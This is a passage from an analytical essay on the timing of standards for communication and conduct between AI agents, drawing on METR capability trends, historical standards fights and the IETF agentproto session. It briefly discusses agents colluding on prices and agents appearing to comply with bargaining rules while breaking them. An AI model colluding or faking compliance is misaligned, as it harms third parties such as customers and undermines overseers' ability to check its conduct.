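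Concern about commitment races rests on theory rather than on incidents between deployed agents. Agents trained on human writing have probably picked up some human ideas of fairness, so they may be less ruthless than the theory assumes. Developers already face a milder version of the problem, because flexible agents tend to give way to inflexible ones. A rule on which commitments agents may make has to be in force before they make the wrong ones, because a later rule can't release an agent from a commitment it can't undo.

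### A hundredfold growth in two years

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

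If the length of tasks agents can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times in two years, growing roughly 100-fold. A two-year standards process that began now would then end when agents could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The trend looks fairly solid on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Over two years, even a 10% error in the doubling time would put the growth anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report, which found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range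 1.3 to 3 times).

What the hundredfold growth means is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on real work inside AI companies. It reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict.

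A more basic problem for conduct rules is that METR doesn't measure how agents treat each other. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed for them useful. Deciding whether a partner has cheated or has a different idea of fairness also takes judgment, so the trend doesn't show whether agents will bargain better or worse in two years.

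As the benchmark horizon, the length of task that agents can complete, grows, agents will probably handle bigger matters. An agent that can manage a project lasting months can also negotiate its contracts. Suppose the harm from having no rule starts at 1 unit a month and grows in proportion to the benchmark horizon. Over two years it adds up to about 520 units, compared with 24 if the monthly harm stayed constant. The first year accounts for only 47 of the 520, and the last four months for more than half. Real harm will probably grow more slowly, but as long as it grows steeply, the second year of waiting does far more harm than the first.

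Fast progress also makes knowledge go out of date. If a body tests agents a year before it publishes a standard, the agents in use at publication will have horizons ten times as long as those of the agents it tested. A rule based on the habits of current agents might soon be obsolete. A rule against the hidden instructions that fooled GPT-4o, for example, would have been. But a body that studies agents for two years has the same problem, because much of its evidence will describe models that few people still use. It risks less by acting early on rules that depend little on how capable agents are, such as a requirement to disclose whom an agent represents.

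### Harm from a rule that comes too early

An early rule can make people trust agents too much. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, agents did far worse in large groups than in small ones. A standards body that had tested only small groups could have certified those agents in good faith. Users might then have stopped checking them and removed the agents' spending limits, even in large markets, where they would do badly.

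The effect on competition is more mixed. Much of the work of complying with a standard is the same for large and small companies. If testing an agent costs $500,000, a company with 10 million accounts, about as many as Muse has, spends 5 cents per account, while a start-up with 10,000 customers spends $50 per customer. Large developers can also more easily spare people to sit on committees. But waiting can favour large developers too. *Position* warns that without shared protocols, switching costs rise and newcomers find it harder to build compatible alternatives. A short, free message format probably helps small developers, while a conduct rule with expensive certification could drive them out.

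Early rules can also prevent useful experiments. OpenAI first offered Dots only to its Pro subscribers. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. Other companies are trying different designs, which vary, for instance, in when an agent should ask its user's permission. If a standard had required one design in September 2026, nobody could now compare the results. Even *Position* accepts that separate efforts speed up experimentation.

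### Who pays for waiting

Developers bear some of the costs of delay themselves. If a company's agents can't communicate with an airline's, the company loses customers or has to pay for a translator between the two systems. That gives it a good reason to settle on a message format quickly, which may be part of why so many companies adopted A2A without being required to.

Collusion mostly hurts people who have no say in when standards are set. When a town's two petrol stations collude, drivers pay more whether or not they have ever used an AI agent. Restaurants lose money when AI assistants hold tables that their users won't use. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, people represented by the weaker model got worse deals without noticing, so they would have had no reason to ask for a rule. In a commitment race, agents that commit too early hurt their own users and everyone who has to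 deal with them later.

Acting too early also harms some groups more than others. Start-ups that had no seat on the committee still have to comply, and users who relied on a certificate bear the losses if the agents misbehave.

A standards body that counts only its members' losses can therefore get the timing wrong. In the first row of the earlier table, the option value of waiting was 20 and the cost of delay was 25, made up of 10 in lost benefits and 15 for displacing settled practice. Suppose the 10 combines a gain of 14 for customers with a loss of 4 for sellers, whose agents the standard would stop from colluding, and that sellers pay all the switching costs. The cost of delay for sellers is 15 − 4 = 11, which is less than the option value of 20. A body made up of sellers would wait, although customers and sellers together would be better off if it acted now.

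## Earlier standards that came early or late

Engineers and regulators have set some standards before anyone understood the subject well, and others only after companies had settled on their own practices. The closest precedent is a pair of languages for software agents, which researchers designed decades before language-model agents existed.

### Agent languages before capable agents

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, KQML, came out of a US Defense Department research program. Finin, McKay and Fritzson (1992), in *An Overview of KQML*, expected it to serve agents that design things together or help plan transport. A KQML message names its sender and receiver and carries content under a label such as "tell". Other labels let an agent ask a question, subscribe to a service or find another agent.

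The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, went further in its December 2002 standard, which defined 22 types of message (FIPA, 2002). Besides giving and requesting information, an agent could call for, make, accept or reject proposals. In one example, an agent offers to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. These messages come closer to bargaining than anything in MCP or A2A, though FIPA did not specify what an agent should offer or when it should accept.

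FIPA defined each type of message by what the sender believes and intends. The basic type is "inform". An agent may inform another of a fact *p* only if it

- believes *p*,
- intends the other agent to believe *p* too, and
- doesn't already believe that the other agent knows whether *p* is true.

FIPA then built more complicated messages out of simple ones. For example, accepting a proposal means informing the receiver that the sender intends the receiver to carry out the proposed action once some condition holds.

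In 1998, when FIPA's language was still a draft, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody could check whether an agent complied with definitions based on its beliefs. If one agent informs another that it is raining, an inspector has to find out whether the first agent believes it. Most agents don't store a list of beliefs, and two agents with identical lists may still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. The inspector therefore has to rely on the designer's documentation, and a designer could comply just by adding a comment that the program is correct.

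The definitions also suit trade badly, because they assume that agents are sincere. Singh pointed out that an agent couldn't even close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because the definitions don't let it tell its partner something the partner already believes. FIPA kept that condition in 2002. In a footnote to the standard, FIPA accepts that an agent might have reasons not to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, but puts these cases out of scope. Most bargainers would settle for a different price from their opening bid, but FIPA leaves that case for a future extension in another note.

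Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create. For example, a seller's agent might have to honor a quoted price if the buyer replied in time, and quote every buyer the same price within a given period. Anyone who could see the agents' dealings could check this without reading their code, which developers may want to keep secret.

Neither language became the common language its designers had hoped for. KQML split into dialects, and agents from different vendors couldn't interpret each other's messages. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate over how to define meaning had crowded out practical issues that developers needed to settle soon. FIPA's message structure lasted better than its definitions of meaning. According to PosoMAS's *Agend Communication Language (ACL)*, several agent platforms support the structure and let developers supply the meaning. Singh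 (2018), in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, adds that the standard meanings were rarely adequate, so developers added further layers of meaning without documenting them.

Singh found the main flaw in FIPA's standard by reasoning, without any capable agents to observe, so acting too early does not fully explain FIPA's problems. The definition of "inform" would be hardly any easier to check on a language model today, and a standard that took the same approach in 2026 would have the same problem. But FIPA could not reasonably have known in 2002 that agents would one day read and write ordinary prose, which makes a fixed list of message types much less useful. On timing, Singh expected the strongest standards to develop in markets that use agents heavily.

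The objection to FIPA's "inform", that outsiders can't verify what an agent believes, is also useful for judging conduct rules. A rule that forbids an agent to bargain "in bad faith" has the same defect, but a rule that it must deliver within a day of payment does not. A standards body can check a draft for this defect now, without waiting for better agents.

### Color television

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides what kinds of signal broadcasters may send. In 1946 the broadcaster CBS asked it to approve a color television system that used a spinning disc with red, blue and green segments. The FCC refused in March 1947. Dishman (2013), in *The Following Program*, uses court records to reconstruct what followed. CBS's rival RCA was working on an electronic system, which it said at the time of the refusal would be ready in four or five years.

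In 1950, after field tests, the FCC chose CBS's color television system. It found that CBS had the best color picture and simple equipment, while RCA's receivers were bulky and reproduced colors poorly. It also knew the main drawback, which was that none of the 7 to 9 million black-and-white sets Americans owned could show a CBS color program, even in black and white, without an attachment. RCA sued. The judges who first heard the case estimated that conversion would cost the public more than $1 billion, or at least $110 per set. They criticized the FCC for hurrying when the industry's scientists might soon find a compatible system, but the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's choice in May 1951.

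According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television*, CBS began regular color broadcasts in New York on June 25, 1951, and stopped them on October 19 because so few people had sets that could receive them. Manufacturers had refused to make the sets, as Time magazine reported in 1953, and in October 1951 the government banned their production because of the Korean War. Meanwhile, an industry committee, the National Television System Committee (NTSC), developed a compatible system from RCA's. The FCC adopted it on December 17, 1953, and dropped the CBS standard.

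The FCC reversed its choice after about three years, and the reversal cost the public little because hardly anyone had bought a color set. In the two-period model, *S* was small. This was partly luck, since many households might have owned CBS sets by 1953 if manufacturers had cooperated and there had been no war. But the case suggests that a standard becomes hard to change when people start using it, which can be well after its official adoption.

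The second standard lasted for decades. When it was almost 40 years old, *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) listed its faults, including flicker, ghosting and low resolution. PAL and SECAM, which much of the rest of the world adopted later, were significantly better. Americans had color first, but they didn't buy color sets in significant numbers until the mid-1960s, at least a decade after many stations could transmit color. A color set cost about $1,000 in 1954, and throughout the 1960s color sets cost three to five times as much as black-and-white ones. High prices and a shortage of color programs would have held sales back under any standard, so viewers might have lost very little if work on this one had continued for another few years.

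Delay had drawbacks too. CBS had also proposed its approach in 1941, and the Early Television Museum suggests that adopting it then or in 1946 might have been feasible because so few people owned sets. By 1950 millions did, and every further year added black-and-white sets that an incompatible system would strand. This burden is *E* in the model, and it fell much more heavily on CBS than on RCA, whose system could work with the sets people already had.

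Farrell and Shapiro compare three rules for choosing among rival systems that are still improving. A regulator can set a deadline and take whichever system is best on that day, wait until one system has a clear lead, or take the first system that reaches a certain quality. Under the clear-lead rule, the regulator may wait far too long if two good systems improve side by side. The quality rule doesn't account for how close the other systems are, although waiting is worth more when several are close to the leader, because the best system is then likely to improve faster. The FCC's 1950 decision looks like a use of the quality rule at a time when RCA was not far behind.

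The FCC used a deadline for high-definition television. Japan had chosen an analog system early in development, and its companies and government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion on that system and related technologies. In the United States, companies were still competing when a late entrant, General Instrument, introduced an all-digital system and pushed its rivals to go digital too. Farrell and Shapiro expected the Japanese system to prove inferior to whichever system won the American competition. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003) reported in *Standards in wireless telephone networks* that there was general agreement that the American approach had produced a better prototype. Waiting helped in this case because General Instrument used the time to develop an all-digital system.

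### AM stereo

In 1958 and 1959, radio makers first asked the FCC to allow stereo on AM stations. The FCC declined in 1961 because it saw little public need or industry desire for it. *FCC Standard-Setting with Regard to FM Stereo and AM Stereo* (Huff, 1991) describes how FM radio did get a stereo standard, which helped it overtake AM by the 1970s and 1980s.

When AM stereo came up again around 1980, five systems were competing and the FCC meant to pick one. Braun's *AM Stereo and the FCC* (1994) covers the agency's decision in favor of Magnavox's system and the reversal that followed. In March 1982 the FCC gave up choosing and let stations use whichever system they liked, which it called a "bold, new step". The FCC's short official history, *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, describes the result. The companies sued each other for years, and neither broadcasters nor radio manufacturers wanted to invest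 in a system that might lose. In 1992 Congress ordered the FCC to choose a single standard within a year.

The FCC adopted Motorola's AM stereo system in November 1993, more than eleven years after leaving the choice to the market. By then 591 stations used it, over 90% of the total, compared with 37 for Harris's system and fewer than 20 for Kahn's. Manufacturers had sold 24 million radios that could receive it. The decision disrupted little settled practice, since fewer than 60 stations were using a rival system. The loss came from the years in which most stations and manufacturers held back.

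Economists would call the stalemate excess inertia, which Farrell and Saloner described as each side waiting for the other to move. Besen and Johnson (1986), in *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry*, used broadcasting cases to study when market forces are likely to establish a compatible standard. Leaving AM stereo to the market worked like a clear-lead rule without a deadline, in that a standard more or less emerged, but slowly.

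Even with a single standard in 1982, AM stereo might still have failed. Listeners who wanted music in stereo could already get it on FM, and two decades earlier the FCC had doubted that AM stereo would bring much benefit. At least 10% of AM stations were broadcasting in some form of stereo by 1991, so the lack of a standard didn't stop every interested station. The episode is good evidence that an unsettled standard discourages investment, but we can learn little from it about how much the public lost.

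### GSM and the American mobile networks

The United States had one standard for the first generation of mobile phones, which were analog. Most countries in western Europe had their own systems, which were not always compatible, so people had difficulty using their phones abroad. For the second, digital generation, western Europe adopted one standard while the United States used several.

In 1982 the European postal and telecommunications administrations decided to develop a common digital standard, which became GSM. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to deploy it, and by the end of 1993 it had more than a million users in Europe. The FCC let American operators use any digital system they liked. The FCC finished the first auction of the new licenses in March 1995. By then, Gandal and colleagues point out, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator.

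The Europeans committed to a standard before anyone had run a digital network on a large scale. But they had seen the trouble that incompatible analog networks caused travelers, so they knew which problem the standard had to solve. That put them in a better position than FIPA. Today's developers are closer to that position on message formats than on bargaining.

Statistical estimates of how second-generation mobile networks spread suggest that a single standard brought operators into the market sooner and helped the technology spread faster, but that operators competed less aggressively on price when they shared a standard than when they used rival ones. *Choosing Standards*, an economics paper on the first generation of mobile networks, concludes that regulators' delays in choosing or implementing a standard can be extremely costly. In a US example of delay that predates digital standards,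 AT&T proposed a high-capacity mobile service in the 1940s, and the FCC assigned the licenses in the early 1980s.

The United States lagged in digital service partly because the FCC took time to perfect its auctions. That would have delayed a GSM network just as much, so the lack of a single standard does not explain the whole lag.

Incompatibility also did less harm than usual. American networks connected to each other, so customers could call each other whatever system they used. By 2003, three of the systems had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage. Because operators were free to choose, some adopted CDMA, a newer technology that offered more and better data services than GSM. Both main third-generation standards, including WCDMA, the one Europe favored, used coding methods derived from CDMA. European operators therefore benefited first from coordinating early and later from a technology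 their own rules had excluded.

For the third generation of mobile networks, Europe tried to repeat its earlier success but started badly. Its standards institute approved WCDMA in 1999, well before any equipment was available for it, and the European Community required operators to offer third-generation service by the end of 2002. No operator met the deadline with WCDMA. By the end of January 2003, little more than a year after the first WCDMA network opened, WCDMA had 160,000 subscribers worldwide. The rival CDMA2000, an easy upgrade for existing CDMA networks, had almost 32 million. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's choice might prove very costly, but WCDMA eventually overtook CDMA2000. They left open whether mandated or market standards had served mobile users better.

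### OSI, TCP/IP and the two elephants

The internet's rules, TCP/IP, began as a project of engineers working for the US Defense Department. TCP/IP's main competitor was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that the International Organization for Standardization sponsored. In *The Battle Between Standards*, Maathuis and Smit date the contest from the end of the 1970s to around 1994, when it became clear that TCP/IP had won.

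TCP/IP owed something to an earlier decision not to standardize. In the 1970s an international committee of telephone engineers rejected a proposal for packet-switched networks, which send data in separate chunks, as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, one of the proposers, left international standards-making and went to work with Bob Kahn at the Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop protocols in a setting they controlled. The committee's caution was reasonable given what it knew, but the technology went ahead without the committee having a say in it.

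Some companies adopted OSI before it was clear which standard would win. The computer maker DEC moved its popular networking system to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum, and so ended up with the standard that lost.

Networking textbooks often explain OSI's defeat with a theory of timing that they credit to David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. According to the theory, a new subject attracts a burst of research, then a burst of investment once companies see that they can make money from it. The time to write a standard is in the lull between the two. Before then, people don't understand the subject well enough, and afterward companies ignore the standard because they have already invested in their own methods. The theory is called "The Apocalypse of the Two Elephants" because the two bursts can crush a standard between them.

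The attribution of the name to David Clark is doubtful, since his own page at MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, *David Clark*) lists it with the comment "I never said that". Clark's well-known 1992 talk to the IETF used elephants in a different sense. Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, recalls them as "distant elephants", meaning future problems such as security and addressing that engineers needed to face early.

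The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody knows how long a lull will last until the investment arrives. There may also be no lull. With AI agents, the bursts of research and investment have overlapped. Developers had published tens of thousands of MCP servers while researchers were still running the first large experiments on how agents treat one another.

OSI doesn't fit the theory neatly either. It came late, because TCP/IP was already in use, but also early, because it had far less operating experience behind it than TCP/IP did. In *Quantifying OSI*, a discussion on a mailing list about internet history, one engineer recalls that by 1989 the real difference between the two was their hours of operation and the improvements that resulted. Some faults appeared only after long use. In 1988, the engineer found a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in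 an unlucky order, in the internet's email standard after five years of use and probably well over a billion messages. A committee would probably not have found it by studying the specification for another two years.

Other explanations have little to do with timing. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes Andrew Sullivan's summary of a book by the historian Andrew Russell. On this account, OSI was held back because its procedures were in an important sense more open than those behind TCP/IP, while the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. Price may have mattered too. In another message in *Quantifying OSI*, Carl Malamud remembers spending thousands of dollars on copies of the OSI specifications. Maathuis and Smit also raise the possibility that engineers simply judged TCP/IP to be technically and economically better.

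These readings lead to different advice on standards for agents. If OSI failed because it came at the wrong time, a standards body should think hard about its schedule. If it failed because too many parties had to agree, starting two years earlier or later would have made little difference, and the body should worry more about the size of its committee. We can't tell from this case alone which reading is right, since OSI was slow partly because so many parties had to agree.

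### How far the comparison goes

Half a dozen cases are too few to separate the effects of timing from everything else that varied. Color television was affected by a war and GSM by a badly timed auction, and the owners of the AM stereo systems spent years in court. The cases are also not a random sample, because people write histories of standards that failed badly or spread worldwide, and seldom of the many that arrived at a reasonable time and worked well enough. So the cases can show that a certain kind of mistake is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens. They don't help in choosing a value for *p*, the chance that a standards body's favorite is right.

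Nearly all of these earlier standards also concern compatibility. Companies fought over whose system would win, but once a standard was in place, everyone who used it wanted it to work, because nobody benefits from a television that misreads the signal. With rules on bargaining, an AI agent may gain a good deal by appearing to comply while breaking them, and its developer may gain by testing compliance leniently. Color television and GSM are therefore reasonable guides to when to set message formats and some rules on identity. The only precedent for conduct rules is FIPA, which defined messages for agents that buy and sell but then declared insincere messages out of scope.

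## How standards bodies judge whether a subject is ready

Historians can judge the timing of color television or OSI in hindsight, but a standards body has to decide before it knows the outcome. The IETF has a procedure for deciding whether to start work on a subject, and in July 2026 it applied that procedure to communication between agents.

### From an idea to a working group

Most IETF standards come from working groups, each with a charter that sets out what it will produce and what is out of scope. People who want a new group usually begin with informal meetings and a mailing list, and can then ask for a Birds of a Feather session, or BoF. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes this as an initial discussion, which people must request well before the meeting.

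At a BoF meant to form a group, the chairs ask for a show of hands on a list of questions. The result isn't binding, because the chairs still have to confirm any agreement on the mailing list. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the people who direct the IETF's technical areas, then decides whether to approve the charter.

Agent communication took about eight months to reach a group-forming session. In November 2025, Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague held a side meeting in Montreal. According to the IETF post on agentic AI, 125 people attended in person and about as many online. A session in Shenzhen in March 2026 surveyed work inside and outside the IETF. It was not meant to form a group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. On June 11, the IETF approved a request for a group-forming session.

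The request form has questions about what already exists and what is missing. In answer, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) named MCP, A2A and a framework called AGNTCY, and proposed a new protocol for long-lived sessions between agents. Six of the nine people behind the request worked for network equipment makers (Huawei, Cisco and Nokia).

In a message to a W3C mailing list, Raggett described an earlier version of the proposal that also included a protocol for agents to work together on tasks, with A2A as its starting point. By July the proposal no longer included that protocol, and A2A was one of the protocols that might run on top of the proposed one.

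### The session of July 23, 2026

Under its draft charter, the proposed group, agentproto, would produce the session protocol, a framework showing how that protocol would fit with others, and papers on use cases and gaps. The charter is reproduced in the meeting slides, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026).

In the proponents' main example, a user whose agent has arranged a business trip through several companies' agents asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agents, possibly while one of them is transferring a large amount of data. The proponents argued in their slides that HTTP, the web's basic protocol, can't manage this because it treats each request separately.

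Toward the end of the two-hour session, the chairs asked for a show of hands. The table gives the counts from the IETF's draft minutes (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
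| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The IETF attendance list has 368 names, but the question on forming a group drew 210 answers and the question on scope drew 202, so many attendees did not answer. Most of those who did wanted a group but rejected the proposed scope. If everyone who answered the scope question also answered the question on forming a group, at least 68 people held both views.

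The 124 votes against the scope reflect different objections. Some speakers wanted a narrower scope, such as Stephen Farrell, who suggested dropping the framework. Others wanted a broader one, including Pamela Dingle, who thought the charter might need to cover how to revoke a session after it starts. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete".

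The first question is also hard to interpret because it combines three questions. People would have voted no if they thought the problem was poorly understood, which is a reason to wait, or if they thought it wasn't worth solving, which is a reason never to start. The 72 no votes therefore show that a large minority had doubts, but not how many people thought it was too early.

Willingness to implement looks like the weakest result. The chairs added that question at the session, and only 110 people answered it. Less than a third as many people offered to implement the protocols as to write or review drafts. But many who attend IETF meetings don't write this kind of software, and a show of hands gives the maintainers of a widely used protocol no more weight than anyone else. If the maintainers of MCP and A2A adopted the session protocol, it could succeed with very few other volunteers. Santosh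 Pallagatti asked what would motivate them to adopt it, since both protocols already handle sessions and context at scale. Somebody from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which was an encouraging sign.

The eight questions addressed only part of what matters to a decision on timing. In the two-period model, whether people understand the problem affects *p*, the chance that the favored standard is right, and the need for interoperability affects *b*, the benefit of having a standard early. None of the questions covered how much people would learn by waiting, how much it would cost to replace a wrong standard, or how quickly rival practices were becoming established.

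These omissions matter less at this stage than they would later, because forming a group doesn't settle the standard. A group can spend a year or two comparing use cases and testing prototypes. Someone who thought the standard should wait until 2028 could have voted to form the group in 2026 without contradiction.

### Arguments for starting and for waiting

The proponents mainly worried about fragmentation. Hesham Moussa and Arashmid Akhavain of Huawei argued that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY each manage sessions differently, so agents that use them won't work together without a common layer. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks with no standard format, so developers have to write custom code for each pair.

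Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation could also be early experimentation. The same facts fit both descriptions, and which one is right depends on whether developers will drop their incompatible designs without being pushed. Developers have largely done so for messages between agents, as Edwards found, but not for identity.

MCP was changing during the debate, and Maxwell Gerber pointed out that its next version would remove sessions. A session standard written a year earlier might have relied on a feature that MCP's maintainers then decided to drop, which is some support for waiting. Rosenberg took MCP's difficulty with sessions as evidence that developers needed a better way to provide them.

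Farrell's argument for waiting concerned the security of delegation between agents. When one agent passes a task to another, which passes part of it to a third, each needs some proof of what it may do on the user's behalf. Farrell considered this information very complicated and saw no proof of concept showing that anyone could handle it safely. Farrell suggested that the group let others produce one and then decide which gaps to fill. Cullen Jennings agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but thought the IETF's rigor on security was a reason to do the work there.

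Farrell's argument is strong when applied to permissions, because a flawed standard could expose people's accounts from the first day. In the model's terms, *b* could be negative. But waiting for a proof of concept works only if someone outside the IETF builds one and publishes enough detail for others to judge it. A company could instead build a system that suits its own products and have millions of users before anyone else examines it.

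Some participants were concerned with the IETF's own position. Weiqiang Cheng wanted it to set up groups to keep pace with outside communities, and Suresh Krishnan asked for a time limit on comments to preserve momentum. An organization that falls behind loses influence, as the telephone engineers did when they rejected packet switching. But this concerns who writes the standard, and it doesn't show that users would benefit from an earlier one.

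Near the end, Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if its framework turned out to be wrong. This was the closest anyone came to asking how hard it would be to switch, and the draft minutes record no answer. Eliot Lear had mentioned the risk that a framework might go unused, recalling an earlier one that arguably nobody ever deployed. An unused framework would at least be easy to replace, as CBS's color system was.

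Brian Trammell proposed standardizing only the smallest set of features that agents need, which would require less knowledge at the start. One candidate was an identifier that travels with a task from agent to agent, plus simple rules for passing it on. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has such an identifier, and Trammell replied that the group could define the identifier's meaning so that it would fit into A2A and other protocols. A mistake in a definition this small would probably be easier to correct than one in a whole framework.

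### The case that it is not too soon

*Position*, which appeared in 2025 and is now in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference, responds to the view that competition should settle which protocol is best. It cites messaging apps, where competition produced dominant apps, but most of them can't exchange messages with one another and users are locked in. The paper also warned that A2A might become influential without being neutral. That danger has receded somewhat because a foundation now houses A2A.

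The paper also describes a prototype that lets agents using different protocols find each other and hold a conversation. It required changes to the code of A2A, Agora and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, about 200 lines for each. In a test with two agents, the changes added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a request, while the language model took 3.3 seconds on average to write its reply.

Each agent publishes a document explaining what it needs and what it can do, in plain language if its developer likes, instead of using a fixed message format. Another agent reads the document and asks questions if anything is unclear. The standard specifies where to find the document but little about its contents, so writing it takes less foresight than writing FIPA's list of message types did. But agents don't always notice when something is unclear, as the two copies of Grok 3 showed with their maze coordinates.

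The prototype is the kind of proof of concept Farrell wanted, but for a different problem. It shows that agents can exchange messages across protocols. The paper relies on existing web tools for permissions and calls the flow of private data between agents an important open problem.

The small amount of code also weakens the argument for urgency. If 200 lines are enough to connect a protocol to the others, developers could presumably add them in 2028 too. Companies that profit from keeping their users locked in might be harder to persuade by then, but the number of lines doesn't measure that.

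Supporters of early standards also disagree about what agents need. *Position* argues that HTTP and ordinary web sessions, like those that keep a shopper logged in to a store, are enough for a conversation between two agents. According to the agentproto slides, HTTP is not enough. Both may be right, because a short exchange between two agents is much simpler than a trip that involves voice, video and several companies. A body that wants a minimal standard must first decide which of these uses to support.

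### After the July session

Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for the proposal, promised a new mailing list, and the chairs invited changes to the charter. Hayes (2026) reported in a trade article, *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, that the group "was chartered with strong consensus", but that consensus was a show of hands, which can't charter a group.

The IETF met again in San Francisco in November. The agenda for a session called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do with the authority people give them, listed agentproto as related work alongside OAuth and others. By early December, 13 months after the first side meeting, agentproto seems to have had no approved charter. If the length of the software tasks agents can complete doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it grew about twelvefold in that time.

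The AUDIT session took up a subject that had caused trouble in July. The agentproto charter promised that people could audit what agents do, but left identity to other groups. Naveed Ihsanullah objected that those groups work on credentials that expire, while an audit is useful only if it can establish who was responsible for an agent. Identity was still a recurring theme in November, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Flanagan came away wondering why people want to identify agents and what identifying them means for those the agents act for.

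### What the charter left out

The draft charter puts "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics" out of scope, which excludes almost all conduct rules. It also excludes "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up, though protocols may still include a step for the user to confirm an action.

Altanai Bisht objected to the second exclusion. Bisht didn't expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. The draft minutes record no objection to leaving out agents' behavior and decision-making.

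An example in the slides shows what the charter covers and what it leaves out. A user planning to visit three cities decides to visit only two. The agents then have to work out which bookings to cancel, whether anyone has paid and whether refunds are due. With a session protocol, the hotel's agent could know exactly which booking the user wants to cancel. The protocol wouldn't determine whether the hotel's agent should offer a refund, or what the user's agent may do if the hotel's agent refuses.

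The exclusion is sensible for this group because engineers who design network protocols don't usually decide how a model bargains. The charter also assigns permissions to other IETF groups, but an agent with permission to spend $500 can still bargain unfairly.

### Other bodies

Anyone can propose a community group at the W3C, which sets standards for the web, and the group needs only five supporters to start. One such group, on agent protocols, was meeting in late 2025. The W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), an index of the group's mailing list, also shows someone looking for one more supporter for a group on the meaning of agents' messages. Community groups can publish specifications, but these aren't official W3C standards.

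ISO, IEEE, the ITU's standards arm and several industry groups are also working on parts of AI, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*. It isn't clear whether any of them, or the US standards agency NIST, has started work on rules for how agents from rival companies should bargain or retaliate.

Some existing work comes close to setting rules for conduct. An IETF group called AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content. According to Flanagan, it doesn't try to enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respected them. AIPREF therefore helps to define compliant behavior but leaves out the other two parts of a complete conduct rule, which are a test for departures and a response to them. A standards body could start the same way with bargaining, by standardizing how an agent states which principle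 of fairness it follows. In the contract game, two agents that could read such statements would at least know why they were about to sign different drafts.

An industry protocol nicknamed Poppy lets companies set limits on visiting agents. The Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, but lets an agent see reservations only after its user signs in and book only with the user's approval. Such limits might suit a company that would otherwise block agents completely, as Amazon blocked Muse. The protocol doesn't cover negotiating the price of a room.

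### A readiness test for conduct rules

A body that took up conduct rules could start with the IETF's questions, but it would need different evidence to answer them. Engineers can usually see at once, and agree, that two agents have failed to exchange messages, but when a negotiation collapses, one agent may have cheated or the two may have had different ideas of fairness. To show that it understands the problem, the body would need evidence that its test for defection can distinguish cheating from a disagreement about fairness.

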